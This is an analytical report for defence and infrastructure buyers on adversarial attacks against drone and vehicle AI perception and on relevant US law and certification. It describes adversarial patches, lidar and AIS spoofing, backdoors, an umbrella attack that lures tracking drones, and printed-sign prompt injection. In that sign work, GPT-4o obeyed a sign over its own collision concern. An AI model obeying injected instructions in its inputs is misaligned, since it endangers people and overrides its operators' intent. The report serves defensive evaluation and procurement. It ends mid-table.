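# Certifying unmanned systems against attacks on AI perception: what defence and critical-infrastructure buyers require

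## What unmanned systems perceive, and how that can be attacked

An unmanned system (UxS) is a vehicle with no crew aboard that operates in the air, on land, or on or under water. Many now carry AI perception, machine-learning software that turns sensor data into detections of objects, tracks of moving targets, maps or estimates of the vehicle's own position. Armed forces use it to find and follow targets, some US police departments use tracking drones to follow individuals, and companies use it for inspections that people find dangerous or tedious. A perception attack deliberately tries to make the software report something false or miss something real.

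By 2014, researchers had shown that someone who controls the input to a learned model can manipulate its output. It is much less clear how much this matters in the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, writes that the operational security risks of AI in military ground and air vehicles "remain largely unknown", because researchers have typically tested the attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The assessment appears in its summary of *SABER*, a programme to build a team that attacks such systems.

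### From light to a flight command

A drone that follows a person by camera usually has two control loops, as *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes. The inner loop, in the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out navigation commands. The outer loop produces those commands by processing the image, tracking the person, estimating the distance and planning the path.

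A drone's visual perception begins when light from the scene passes through a lens onto a sensor, and an attacker can interfere at this stage without touching the drone. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes attacks that change the object the camera looks at from attacks that disturb how the camera forms its image. An adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern designed to mislead a vision model, is an example of the first type, and a projector aimed at the lens is an example of the second.

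In the next stage, preprocessing, software resizes, crops and corrects the picture before the model receives it. An attacker who could reach the image at this point could alter individual pixels, which is how the early laboratory experiments worked. Researchers at RAND, the US policy research institute, consider that impractical in a military setting, since an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. That is persuasive for a drone that does all its computing on board, but not every drone does. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, describe a design in which the camera sends its pictures over Wi-Fi to a separate controller, which sends flight instructions back the same way. An attacker who controls that link can alter the pictures in transit, which causes the drone to receive wrong velocity commands.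 A buyer therefore has reason to ask where the processing happens.

The detector then gives each object it finds in the picture a box, a label and a confidence score. An attacker may want it to miss an object, report one that isn't there or mislabel one. Drones that use cameras to avoid obstacles also estimate depth and divide the image into regions. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) also counts these functions among the targets.

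Tracking ties the detections together over time. In the design that Xie and colleagues describe, the drone stores a picture of the chosen person (the template frame) and looks for the same person in each new picture (the search frame). The tracking model F returns M candidate boxes:

$$\{(cx_j, cy_j, w_j, h_j, s_j)\}_{j=1}^{M} = F(I_{\text{search}} \mid I_{\text{template}})$$

Each candidate has a centre (cx, cy), a width w, a height h and a confidence score s, and the drone follows the candidate with the highest score.

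The last step turns that box into movement. Most drones of this kind turn and climb to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and fly forward or back to keep it the same size as in the template, without measuring the distance to the person. The control software therefore treats a shrinking box as a sign that the person is walking away. If an attacker can make the tracker draw the box too small, the drone flies closer to the person.

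How far the drone closes in follows from simple camera geometry. A person of height H at distance d appears in the image with a height proportional to H/d. If the attack multiplies the measured height by a factor k smaller than 1, the drone has to fly to k times its set following distance to restore the box to its proper size. With k at one half, a drone set to follow at ten metres settles at five, provided the attack keeps working as the view changes. Xie and colleagues built an attack on this principle and used it to capture or crash commercial drones. During such an attack, the tracker still has its target, and the control software responds correctly to a false measurement.

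Lopez Pellicer and colleagues sort attacks by whether they disturb perception, planning or control. They would class a stop sign misread as a speed limit as a planning attack, because the car still detects a sign, and a patterned shirt that prevents the car from detecting a pedestrian as a perception attack. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because in both cases the camera worked and the software misread the image. Both are therefore perception attacks in the sense used here. More usefully, they point out that perception output feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a small perception error can grow before it reaches the motors.

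### Types of attack, and failures that are not attacks

The standard definitions come from the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). The category most relevant here is evasion, in which an attacker changes the input to a trained model while it is in use. In the textbook version, the attacker adds a change δ to an input x, keeps δ below a limit ε so that a person notices nothing, and changes the model's output. In a physical attack, a patch can be garish as long as it is small or ordinary enough that nobody removes it, but it has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues observe that people may take such patterns for decoration or vandalism.

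Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later triggers the failure by showing the finished model the same pattern. The model behaves normally at all other times, so a tester who doesn't know the pattern will probably not find the backdoor during acceptance tests. The attacker may also tamper with the model itself, for instance as a supplier of ready-made models that others build on.

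Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as counterfeit satellite-navigation signals or laser pulses that a lidar (a laser range scanner) registers as an obstacle. Spoofing can overlap with evasion. Counterfeit navigation signals can deceive a receiver that contains no machine learning, but false lidar points usually reach a learned detector, and aiming a projector at a camera could count as either spoofing or evasion. If a requirement names only one of the two, the buyer and supplier could dispute what the supplier promised.

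In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker learns how a drone's perception model works by querying it or by taking one of the drones apart. This does not by itself make a drone misperceive anything, but the attacker can then take their time preparing an evasion attack.

Fog, glare and unfamiliar scenery can produce the same wrong output as a patch, but they are a different problem. DARPA distinguishes natural degradation, where conditions drift away from those in the training data, from cases where an adversary controls the input, and notes that a significant amount of work has gone into the first. NIST likewise leaves plain inaccuracy outside its taxonomy. The two are separated because an attacker can deliberately search for weaknesses. A detector that fails on one scene in ten thousand may be acceptable in rain, which will seldom produce that scene, but an attacker can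 find the scene in advance and produce it on demand.

The word "robustness" does not distinguish between natural changes in a system's inputs and changes made by an attacker. It means only that performance holds up when inputs change, so a supplier can truthfully call a drone robust based on tests in rain and dust.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose a stricter rule for telling attack from accident in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. They count a failure as a successful attack only if it involves a feasible path for the adversary, a defined threat model, an observable behaviour of the AI and a violated operational objective. A drone that loses its target in fog meets the last two conditions but not the first.

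### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. NIST divides attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and possibly its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the trained parameters, for example.

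White-box attacks on drones on open sale are more practical than NIST suggests. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box analysis mainly as a way to test against the worst case, but Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can identify the model of drone, buy the same one and reverse-engineer it. An army that loses drones over enemy territory also supplies the enemy with samples. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can prepare an adversarial input on a different AI model, to which he has full access, and it may work on the target as well. Researchers call this transferability.

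How much an attacker knows about a model is separate from how much of its input or training data they can alter. Someone holding up a printed pattern may know the model thoroughly but control only a small part of one camera's view, while someone who has slipped pictures into the training set may know nothing about the finished model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act through learned models, concludes that an attack success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates measured under different threat models are not comparable. A vendor's claim of resistance to 95% of attacks is therefore almost useless to a buyer unless the vendor also states which attacks it covers, who the attackers are and what access they have.

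### Why a secure computer is not enough

Unmanned systems have many ordinary security problems. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's *SoK* reviews 1,899 studies of attacks on unmanned vehicles and arranges them by communication link and by phase of the vehicle's life. The attacks include jamming, false or replayed commands, interception of communications between vehicle and operator, and malicious code planted in flight controllers through maintenance laptops. Engineers can address many of these with familiar measures: encrypting links, signing firmware, patching software, and controlling who may connect which devices.

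A pattern painted on a roof enters the system through the camera rather than over any of those links. The camera works as intended, capturing whatever is in front of it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that the host computer, the credentials and the model's parameters can all remain intact while the system does the wrong thing. Encryption guarantees that the image reaches the processor unaltered, but the image already contains the pattern. Since no break-in took place, the security logs may not show one.

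An early report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributed the vulnerability to inherent limitations of the algorithms, which nobody could then fix, and this has not changed much in principle. There is no faulty line of code to patch. NIST's 2025 report contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, parts of which rest on formal proofs of security. The widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent proofs, and many defences were adopted because they appear to work.

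Ordinary security remains a primary concern. Poisoning may begin with a break-in to a data store, and model theft may begin with a badly protected interface. The Wi-Fi attack described earlier depends on a weak link that encryption could have strengthened. Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect conventional compromise to remain the most important route into many systems. A buyer needs both ordinary security and protection against attacks on perception, with separate evidence for each.

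### The buyers and their vocabulary

Three groups of buyers matter here. Armed forces face opponents with the money and motive to study captured equipment. Civil agencies, such as police and border services, operate among the public and have to answer for mistakes. Operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, ports, transport) use unmanned systems to inspect and guard their sites, and their most likely attacker may be an intruder trying to stay off camera.

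All three use terms that sound alike but commit people to very different things. The definitions below follow *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an American primer. For the last term, they also follow Electropedia's entry *approval* (2013). The example is an invented port authority that wants a drone to patrol its quays.

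| Term | Meaning | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A need or expectation that someone has stated | "The drone shall detect a person at 50 metres, including a person who carries a printed pattern" |
| Standard | A consensus document, approved by a recognised body, for common and repeated use | A published method for testing detectors against printed patterns |
| Test | Determining a characteristic of the product by a set procedure | A laboratory shows the drone several hundred people with patterns and counts the misses |
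| Certificate | A statement by an independent third party that the product has met specified requirements | A body with no stake in the maker or the port confirms that this model meets the standard |
| Approval | Permission to sell or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions | The responsible authority allows patrols over the quay in daylight |

A standard normally binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. Europe has had a standard for AI security since December 2025, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it treats AI as a distinct category of technology with particular risks, including data poisoning. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that fix performance over standards that fix design. For example, a standard for water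 pipes should set the pressure a pipe must withstand and let the maker choose the metal. They also warn against standards that cover too little, since a standard for the cord alone does not ensure that a coffee pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a security certificate that covers a drone's radio link but not its camera is too narrow.

After a test, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If the supplier makes that judgement and vouches for its own product, the result is a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. If an independent body makes the judgement, the result is a certificate. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no word for the result if the buyer makes it, although armed forces often test and accept equipment themselves. The military also uses "certification" for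 the customer's own decision, as when an air force certifies the airworthiness of its own aircraft.

Neither a declaration nor a certificate is a legal guarantee on its own, as ISO/IEC notes, and each applies only to its stated scope. Approval is less strict, because it can be based either on proof that the product meets its requirements or on the completion of a procedure. An authority may therefore approve a drone for purchase because its paperwork is complete and its components come from acceptable countries, even if no one has tested its camera against an adversarial patch.

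## What attacks on drones and vehicles have achieved in experiments

Researchers have published much more about deceiving computer vision than about deceiving whole vehicles. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues kept from 1,041 records, 79 deal specifically with autonomous systems, and only 19 of those are mainly about attacks. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's collection is far larger, but it centres on communication links, and they chose almost all of the studies by title and abstract. They also left out classified and proprietary military evaluations, so armed forces may hold better evidence than the public can read. Evidence of how well the attacks work has to come from individual experiments, whose success rates measure quite different things.

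### How researchers count success

The attack success rate (ASR) is a simple fraction:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{attempts that count}}$$

An attack's success rate depends on which vehicles researchers count and what they count as a success. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera count only vehicles that the model detected before the attack, because an attack can't hide a vehicle that the model already missed. As a control, they also test an ordinary design of the same size in the same place. Any object on a roof may confuse a detector, so they subtract the control's success rate from the attack's and call the difference the net rate. Few vendors' claims include such a control.

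Mean average precision (mAP) measures the detector rather than the attack. The tester sorts the detections by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision p is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall r is the share of the real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve that these two numbers trace for one class of object, such as cars:

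$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of a detector's average precision over all object classes, and a perfect detector scores 100%. An attack can lower mAP by making the detector miss real objects or report false ones, so a fall in mAP does not measure how many vehicles the detector missed.

Both measures usually treat each picture separately, whereas a drone works with a stream of them. Suppose that a drone films a truck for ten seconds at ten frames a second, and that its tracker gives up after ten missed frames in a row. Two hypothetical patterns on the truck's roof might do the following:

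| | Frames in which the detector misses the truck | Frame-level ASR | Longest gap | Outcome for the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 80 of 100, in runs of four | 80% | 4 frames | Drone keeps the truck |
| Pattern B | 15 of 100, in a single run | 15% | 15 frames | Drone loses the truck |

Pattern A's attack success rate (ASR) on single frames is more than five times pattern B's, but only pattern B makes the drone lose its target. A system vulnerable to pattern B could therefore meet a requirement that limits frame-level ASR to 20%.

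### Hiding cars from cameras overhead

Attempts to hide vehicles from aerial detectors go back at least to 2020, when den Hollander and colleagues presented camouflage patches at a conference on AI in defence. Their patches became less effective as the camera moved further away.

Recent results conflict. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, an older detector, with full knowledge of the model. Adding a patch to car roofs in digital images cut mean average precision (mAP) from 56.2% to 6.0%. A patch of random colours cut it to 20.0%, so covering part of the roof accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Simulated bad weather without a patch reduced mAP to 34.2%.

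The outdoor results that Woo and Lee report cover three cars with printed patches, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres, for a total of 7,351 frames. They credit the table of results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old. The table gives the detector's average confidence with the patch as a fraction of its confidence without it. From 40 metres, patches on the roof cut confidence to between 0.20 and 0.34. Patches laid on the ground around the car had done better than roof patches in digital tests, but outdoors they cut confidence only to 0.43 and 0.75, so digital tests alone would have misranked the two attacks.

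A patch can lower a detector's confidence in a car without making the detector miss it. If the detector normally gives the car a confidence of 90% and the patch cuts that to 0.3 of its value, the result is 27%. The operator still sees a box if the supplier has set the threshold below that.

Shrestha and colleagues counted outright misses and found far fewer. They tested four detectors, one of which they had full knowledge of, in a simulated city, using 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres and angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off vertical. They sized their patches to fit on a real roof and compared two versions, one limited to colours their printer could reproduce and one drawn from a standard digital palette. Across the two versions, the detectors lost between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found. The controls accounted for between about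 a third and nine tenths of that loss, and the remainder never exceeded 2.6 percentage points.

The same patches had a much larger effect on some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The net rate reached 59.6 points on one such model and only 1.7 on another. Results for one perception function are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the picture and the patch are the same.

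Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patches, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at matching scale. None of the attacks worked. They report this as an upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate. At the customary 95% confidence level, that is the limit one gets from 21 trials without a success:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is below the limit, so the physical test cannot show whether printing defeated the attack or there were too few trials. The same arithmetic applies when a supplier reports that a drone withstood all 21 attacks in a demonstration.

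An earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues also found that printed patches were much harder to use against overhead detectors than previous work had suggested. The evidence that a single printed patch can reliably hide a vehicle from an airborne detector is weak, though the experiments covered only a handful of models and vehicles.

### Drawing in a drone that follows people

The evidence is stronger for drones that track a target, because Xie and colleagues tested their attack end to end on commercially available models. They used an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker draw its box too small, which exploits the distance control described earlier.

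The researchers first tested the designed umbrella pattern on recorded video, with full knowledge of the four tracking models. Its frame-level success rate, averaged over lenient and strict definitions of success, was 53.6%. For comparison, a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella had a rate of 36.0%. When both the person and the location were new, the pattern's rate fell to 34.0% and the photograph's to 12.6%.

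Next they built their own drone. For safety, an experimenter carried it forward by hand instead of flying it towards anyone, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the box had regained its original size. Every trial ended within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some had started within that range. A threshold of half a metre is more informative. Patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it that close every time, while the researchers' simpler patterns never did.

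Finally they flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing what software was inside:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 80% |

With only ten flights, six successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so it is unlikely that they were merely responding to an object covering the person. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers before publishing.

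This experiment also shows that a frame-level score can understate an attack's effect over a whole track. The pattern that worked on the commercial drones had scored only 18.2% on average against tracking models other than the one it was made for, and a buyer who had seen only that frame-level figure might have dismissed it. Xie and colleagues explain that their frame-level measure is demanding, so a pattern that shrinks the box moderately in every frame gets only a middling score, even though it can bring the drone much closer.

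People nearby might not notice the attack either. Of 200 people shown nine umbrellas, only ten picked the adversarial one as the most suspicious.

### Inventing obstacles for cars and ships

Many vehicles combine several sensors, partly so that one can expose another's errors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack on a driving system that combines camera and lidar. The attack gives both sensors evidence of the same non-existent object. The system accepted the phantom in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). Phantom vehicles succeeded in 176 of 200 attempts and phantom pedestrians in 166 of 200. The rate was probably slightly higher for vehicles because a large object produces a denser cloud of lidar points.

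These attempts injected false points into the lidar data, so the rate measures how readily the system accepts consistent false data once it has arrived. It does not show whether an attacker could deliver that data on a real road, by aiming light or laser pulses at a moving car, or whether the car would then brake.

An attacker may be able to fool lidar with physical objects, without sending false signals. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers placed specially shaped objects in the scene. Lidar detectors missed real obstacles or reported false ones, although the researchers had no access to the vehicle's hardware or software. The errors persisted over time and gave downstream software plausible inputs. Such an attack resembles pattern B in the example above, and a filter that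 discards brief flickers would not remove it.

There is less evidence from attacks at sea. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested both attacks and defences on autonomous vessels. They studied software that helps an operator on shore understand what is around a remotely controlled ship, using cameras, radar and AIS, the radio messages in which ships report their identity and position. A basic system that combined these sources still accepted a false contact when the attacker coordinated false AIS messages with the radar and camera detections of a small object, such as a buoy.

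The main figures from this work describe an improved system rather than the attacks. The system reduced the loss, a measure of the model's error, by up to 35% for successful attacks that altered several inputs and by up to 100% for successful patches and spoofing. These are best-case figures, so they cannot be compared with the success rates from cars and drones. The sea trials do add realism, and Walter and colleagues report notable disparities between results in the laboratory and on the water.

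### Signs that vision-language models obey

Some experimental drones and robots send camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. Other software turns the answer into movement. Anyone who holds a sign in front of the camera can add words to the model's input, and the model may treat them as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Requirements written for adversarial patches don't suit this attack well, because the model reads the sign correctly. A contract that forbids only missed objects and false detections would not cover it.

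Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried such signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and on InternVL2.5, a small model that anyone can download. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models. The attacker could send queries to the model and knew the standing instructions that the operator had given it, but not its inner workings. The researchers used just over a hundred images, which came from simulators for the two drone tasks and from real car cameras for the driving task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer, on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs:

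| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a particular police car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Decide what a car should do next | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The columns without a sign matter as much as the others because they show how often each model gave the attacker's answer without being attacked. InternVL did so in a third of the driving cases, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o performed much better than InternVL without a sign, but the sign affected it far more. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading text. A buyer who chooses a more capable model may therefore get one that is more vulnerable to this attack.

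They also ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one, even as its height, viewing angle and lighting changed. In this case, the attack was more effective over a whole flight than on single pictures.

A physical test used a small robot car with another robot blocking its way, and scored the commands that the models gave in response to photographs from the car's camera. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign, in 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and in 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, and then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

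A conventional adversarial patch did much worse than signs on the landing task, so resistance to patches is poor evidence of resistance to signs. Against a third model, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%.

### What makes an attack stronger or weaker

*Distance.* The umbrella worked at up to 20 metres, which is about as far as consumer drones follow people, and some patterns still worked at 30 or 40. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a zoom lens that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, but they did not test their attack at such ranges. The roof patches that Woo and Lee report cut the detector's confidence to between 0.20 and 0.34 of normal from 40 metres and to between 0.21 and 0.75 from 60. The cars and locations also differed, so distance may not fully explain the weaker effect at 60 metres.

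The viewing angle affects how well these attacks work. In simulation, the umbrella lost little effectiveness when its holder aimed it up to 10 degrees off target, but a great deal at 30 degrees. One of Shrestha and colleagues' roof patches defeated a segmentation model in 10 of 24 overhead views (41.7%), but in only 12.7% of cases across all angles and heights. A supplier may therefore overstate the attack by testing only from overhead, or hide the angle from which it works by averaging the results over every angle.

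*Light and weather.* From 60 metres, a roof patch cut confidence to 21% of normal in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in direct sun. From 40 metres, the light made almost no difference for one car and a modest difference for another. The signs in Burbano and colleagues' robot experiment worked in both good and poor light, though the published rates combine the two. Buyers cannot assume that bad weather protects them, because when Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to the simulated images, GPT-4o's error rate in the police-car task fell from 91% to about 80%, while InternVL's rose from 66.5% to 76.5%.

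Knowledge of the model mattered greatly for the umbrella attack. One version scored 53.6% on the models it was made for but only 4.0% on others. Another scored lower on the known models, at 33.9%, but scored 13.1% on the others. The attack that does most damage in a supplier's laboratory may therefore not be the one that would succeed for an attacker who does not know the model. But for attacks using signs, full access to InternVL brought Burbano and colleagues essentially no improvement.

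*Knowledge of the scene.* Researchers can also tailor an attack to the exact picture the camera will take, which an attacker outdoors can hardly predict. Shrestha and colleagues' tailored attacks succeeded in all 24 overhead views, while a single patch designed for every vehicle succeeded in 41.7%. In the landing task, signs tailored to particular pictures succeeded in 84.4% of cases on those pictures but 48.4% on new ones, where general-purpose signs succeeded in 71.4%.

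One of the checks Xie and colleagues tried raises an alarm when the tracked box stops moving like a pedestrian. It caught the ordinary umbrella attack 60.7% of the time, but only 2.8% of the time when they designed the umbrella's pattern with knowledge of the check.

Of these experiments, only the umbrella study shows an attack succeeding against complete drones as sold. The sign experiments used a commercial model, but in simulators and a research robot. The aerial patches and lidar phantoms were tested on models, and the sea trials used real vessels with awareness software that the researchers had assembled themselves. Results for the three commercial drones are also hard to compare. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, and Xie and colleagues suspect this is because it checks its tracking more carefully than the two lighter models. However, it also started 12 metres away, while the others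 had only about 2 metres to go.

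## What United States law and contracts require

Congress instructs the Secretary of Defense by statute, and the department then writes a policy or amends its contract rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under the rules discussed here, a drone maker has no obligation until contracting officers copy the resulting clauses into its contract. Most American requirements that bear on perception attacks have not reached supplier contracts. The strongest one, in a 2023 Pentagon directive, covers only weapons and binds the department rather than its suppliers.

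### Two sections of the 2026 defence act

Congress sets policy for the armed forces in a yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy for the cybersecurity of all its AI. The policy must address threats specific to AI, and Congress named seven: malicious code hidden in model files, model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and supply-chain attacks.

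The list omits evasion, although most of the experiments described earlier used it. The department could still include evasion, because the list is open-ended and the policy must also set testing standards that keep systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The list does name prompt injection, and the printed signs that Burbano and colleagues showed to vision-language models are a form of it. A policy limited to the listed threats would therefore cover a sign that directs a drone to a landing site, but not a pattern that hides a truck from a detector.

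The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the part aimed at contractors, requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering the workforce, the supply chain, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework must be risk-based, with the level of protection set by how much harm theft or tampering would cause. The department must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such AI to follow the framework. It must also tailor these duties narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow development.

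Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update from the department by 16 June 2026, according to *CMMC for AI* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm adds that the department's last big security scheme for contractors began with the act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025.

A third provision, Section 1533, could matter more for testing. It creates a team to assess AI models across the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the team's task as developing a framework that includes performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The same summary lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts under Section 1512, but in the enacted text both are in Section 1513.

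It is unclear how much of this the department has delivered. Section 1512 also ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before that date, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still due. Congress did not require the department to publish the report, the status update or the policy, so all three may exist without suppliers having seen them.

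### Whether a deceptive object counts as tampering

Section 1513 requires the framework to address "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems", which Congress did not define. In ordinary English, tampering with a device means interfering with the device itself, so painting a pattern on a truck would not be tampering with the drone that films it. Crowell & Moring read the phrase in much this way, as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes. The rest of the section supports this reading, because it defines the protected technology as the system and its components, such as source code, model weights and development data. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on weapons also supports it, calling for "anti-tamper mechanisms" and, separately, for resilience against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

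The wording could also be read more widely, to include deceptive objects. Machine-learning researchers use the word "adversarial" for this sort of manipulated input, and Congress asked for a framework that covers "all relevant aspects" of AI security, again leaving the list open. A picture with a hostile pattern in it could even be considered compromised data. These arguments probably allow the department to include deceptive objects but do not oblige it to. A buyer who wants protection against them should say so explicitly in the contract, because a supplier could easily argue that "tampering" does not cover them.

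Congress named data poisoning only as a supply-chain risk. That category fits a dataset or ready-made model that the supplier bought from someone else, and the framework's provisions on insider threats would cover an employee who corrupts the training data. It is less clear that either covers an opponent who stages scenes for a drone to record, knowing that the maker will later train on the recordings.

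Small drones will probably also be a low priority. Congress told the department to prioritise "the most highly capable artificial intelligence systems" that may attract attackers, and to give the most sensitive ones protection similar to that of national security systems. A small drone's detector recognises a few kinds of object and runs on a chip that the drone can carry, so it will hardly count as highly capable compared with a large language model. The law still covers it, because the definition includes any machine-learning system that the department acquires, but the requirements for it will probably come later and be lighter.

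That order makes sense if the main worry is a foreign state stealing an advanced model. It is less suitable for perception attacks, because a small detector is also worth stealing. The umbrella experiments showed that an attack can work far better when the attacker has a copy of the right model.

The definition of a contractor may leave another gap, because the duties apply only to entities that have an agreement with the department. A firm that sells its detector to a drone maker has no such agreement, so the drone maker would have to pass the duties on in its contract with that firm.

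### The contractor certification and its suspension

Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well defence contractors protect government information on their own computers. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) sets out its levels and timetable. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the Defense Department's second name since September 2025.) At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified information and uses a NIST list of security controls, SP 800-171. The contract determines whether the contractor or an outside assessor checks compliance. At Level 3, a government centre checks the contractor against that list and some additional controls.

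Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow a year later, government assessments in 2027 and full coverage of defence contracts by November 2028. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended everything after the first phase. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo required contracting officers to remove the outside and government assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. A task force had 60 days to recommend changes, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, but the outcome is unclear. The department says it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" during the review.

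Contractors still have to follow the underlying rules. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) lists DFARS clause 252.204-7012, the NIST controls, the cloud service requirements and the duty to report cyber incidents. For now, the department has gone back from requiring certificates to relying on declarations.

The suspension does limited harm to the security of AI perception, because CMMC covers the contractor's computers and not the product. A company could have passed at Level 3 and still sold a drone that an attacker can lure with a printed umbrella. An extended CMMC could help protect training data from poisoning and models from theft, but it was always unlikely to include tests of how a drone responds to adversarial patterns. However, the suspension leaves no settled way to write Section 1513's requirements into contracts, which will probably delay the AI rules further.

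### What the weapons directive demands

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes much closer to addressing perception attacks. Where a weapon includes AI, the armed services must design it to be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing the defence, so testing only against a fixed set of earlier attack patterns would be a poor way to show this.

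The directive also defines failure broadly, to include failures caused by spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. A deceptive object in front of a camera is therefore clearly covered, though it may not be under Section 1513. But the department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is one in which a weapon attacks something its commander did not mean to attack. The definition therefore puts more emphasis on preventing software from mistaking a bus for a tank than on preventing it from missing a tank.

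How much of the directive applies depends on whether the vehicle is armed and who selects the target, as these invented examples show:

| System | Testing rules apply? | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that reports vehicles to an operator | No | No |
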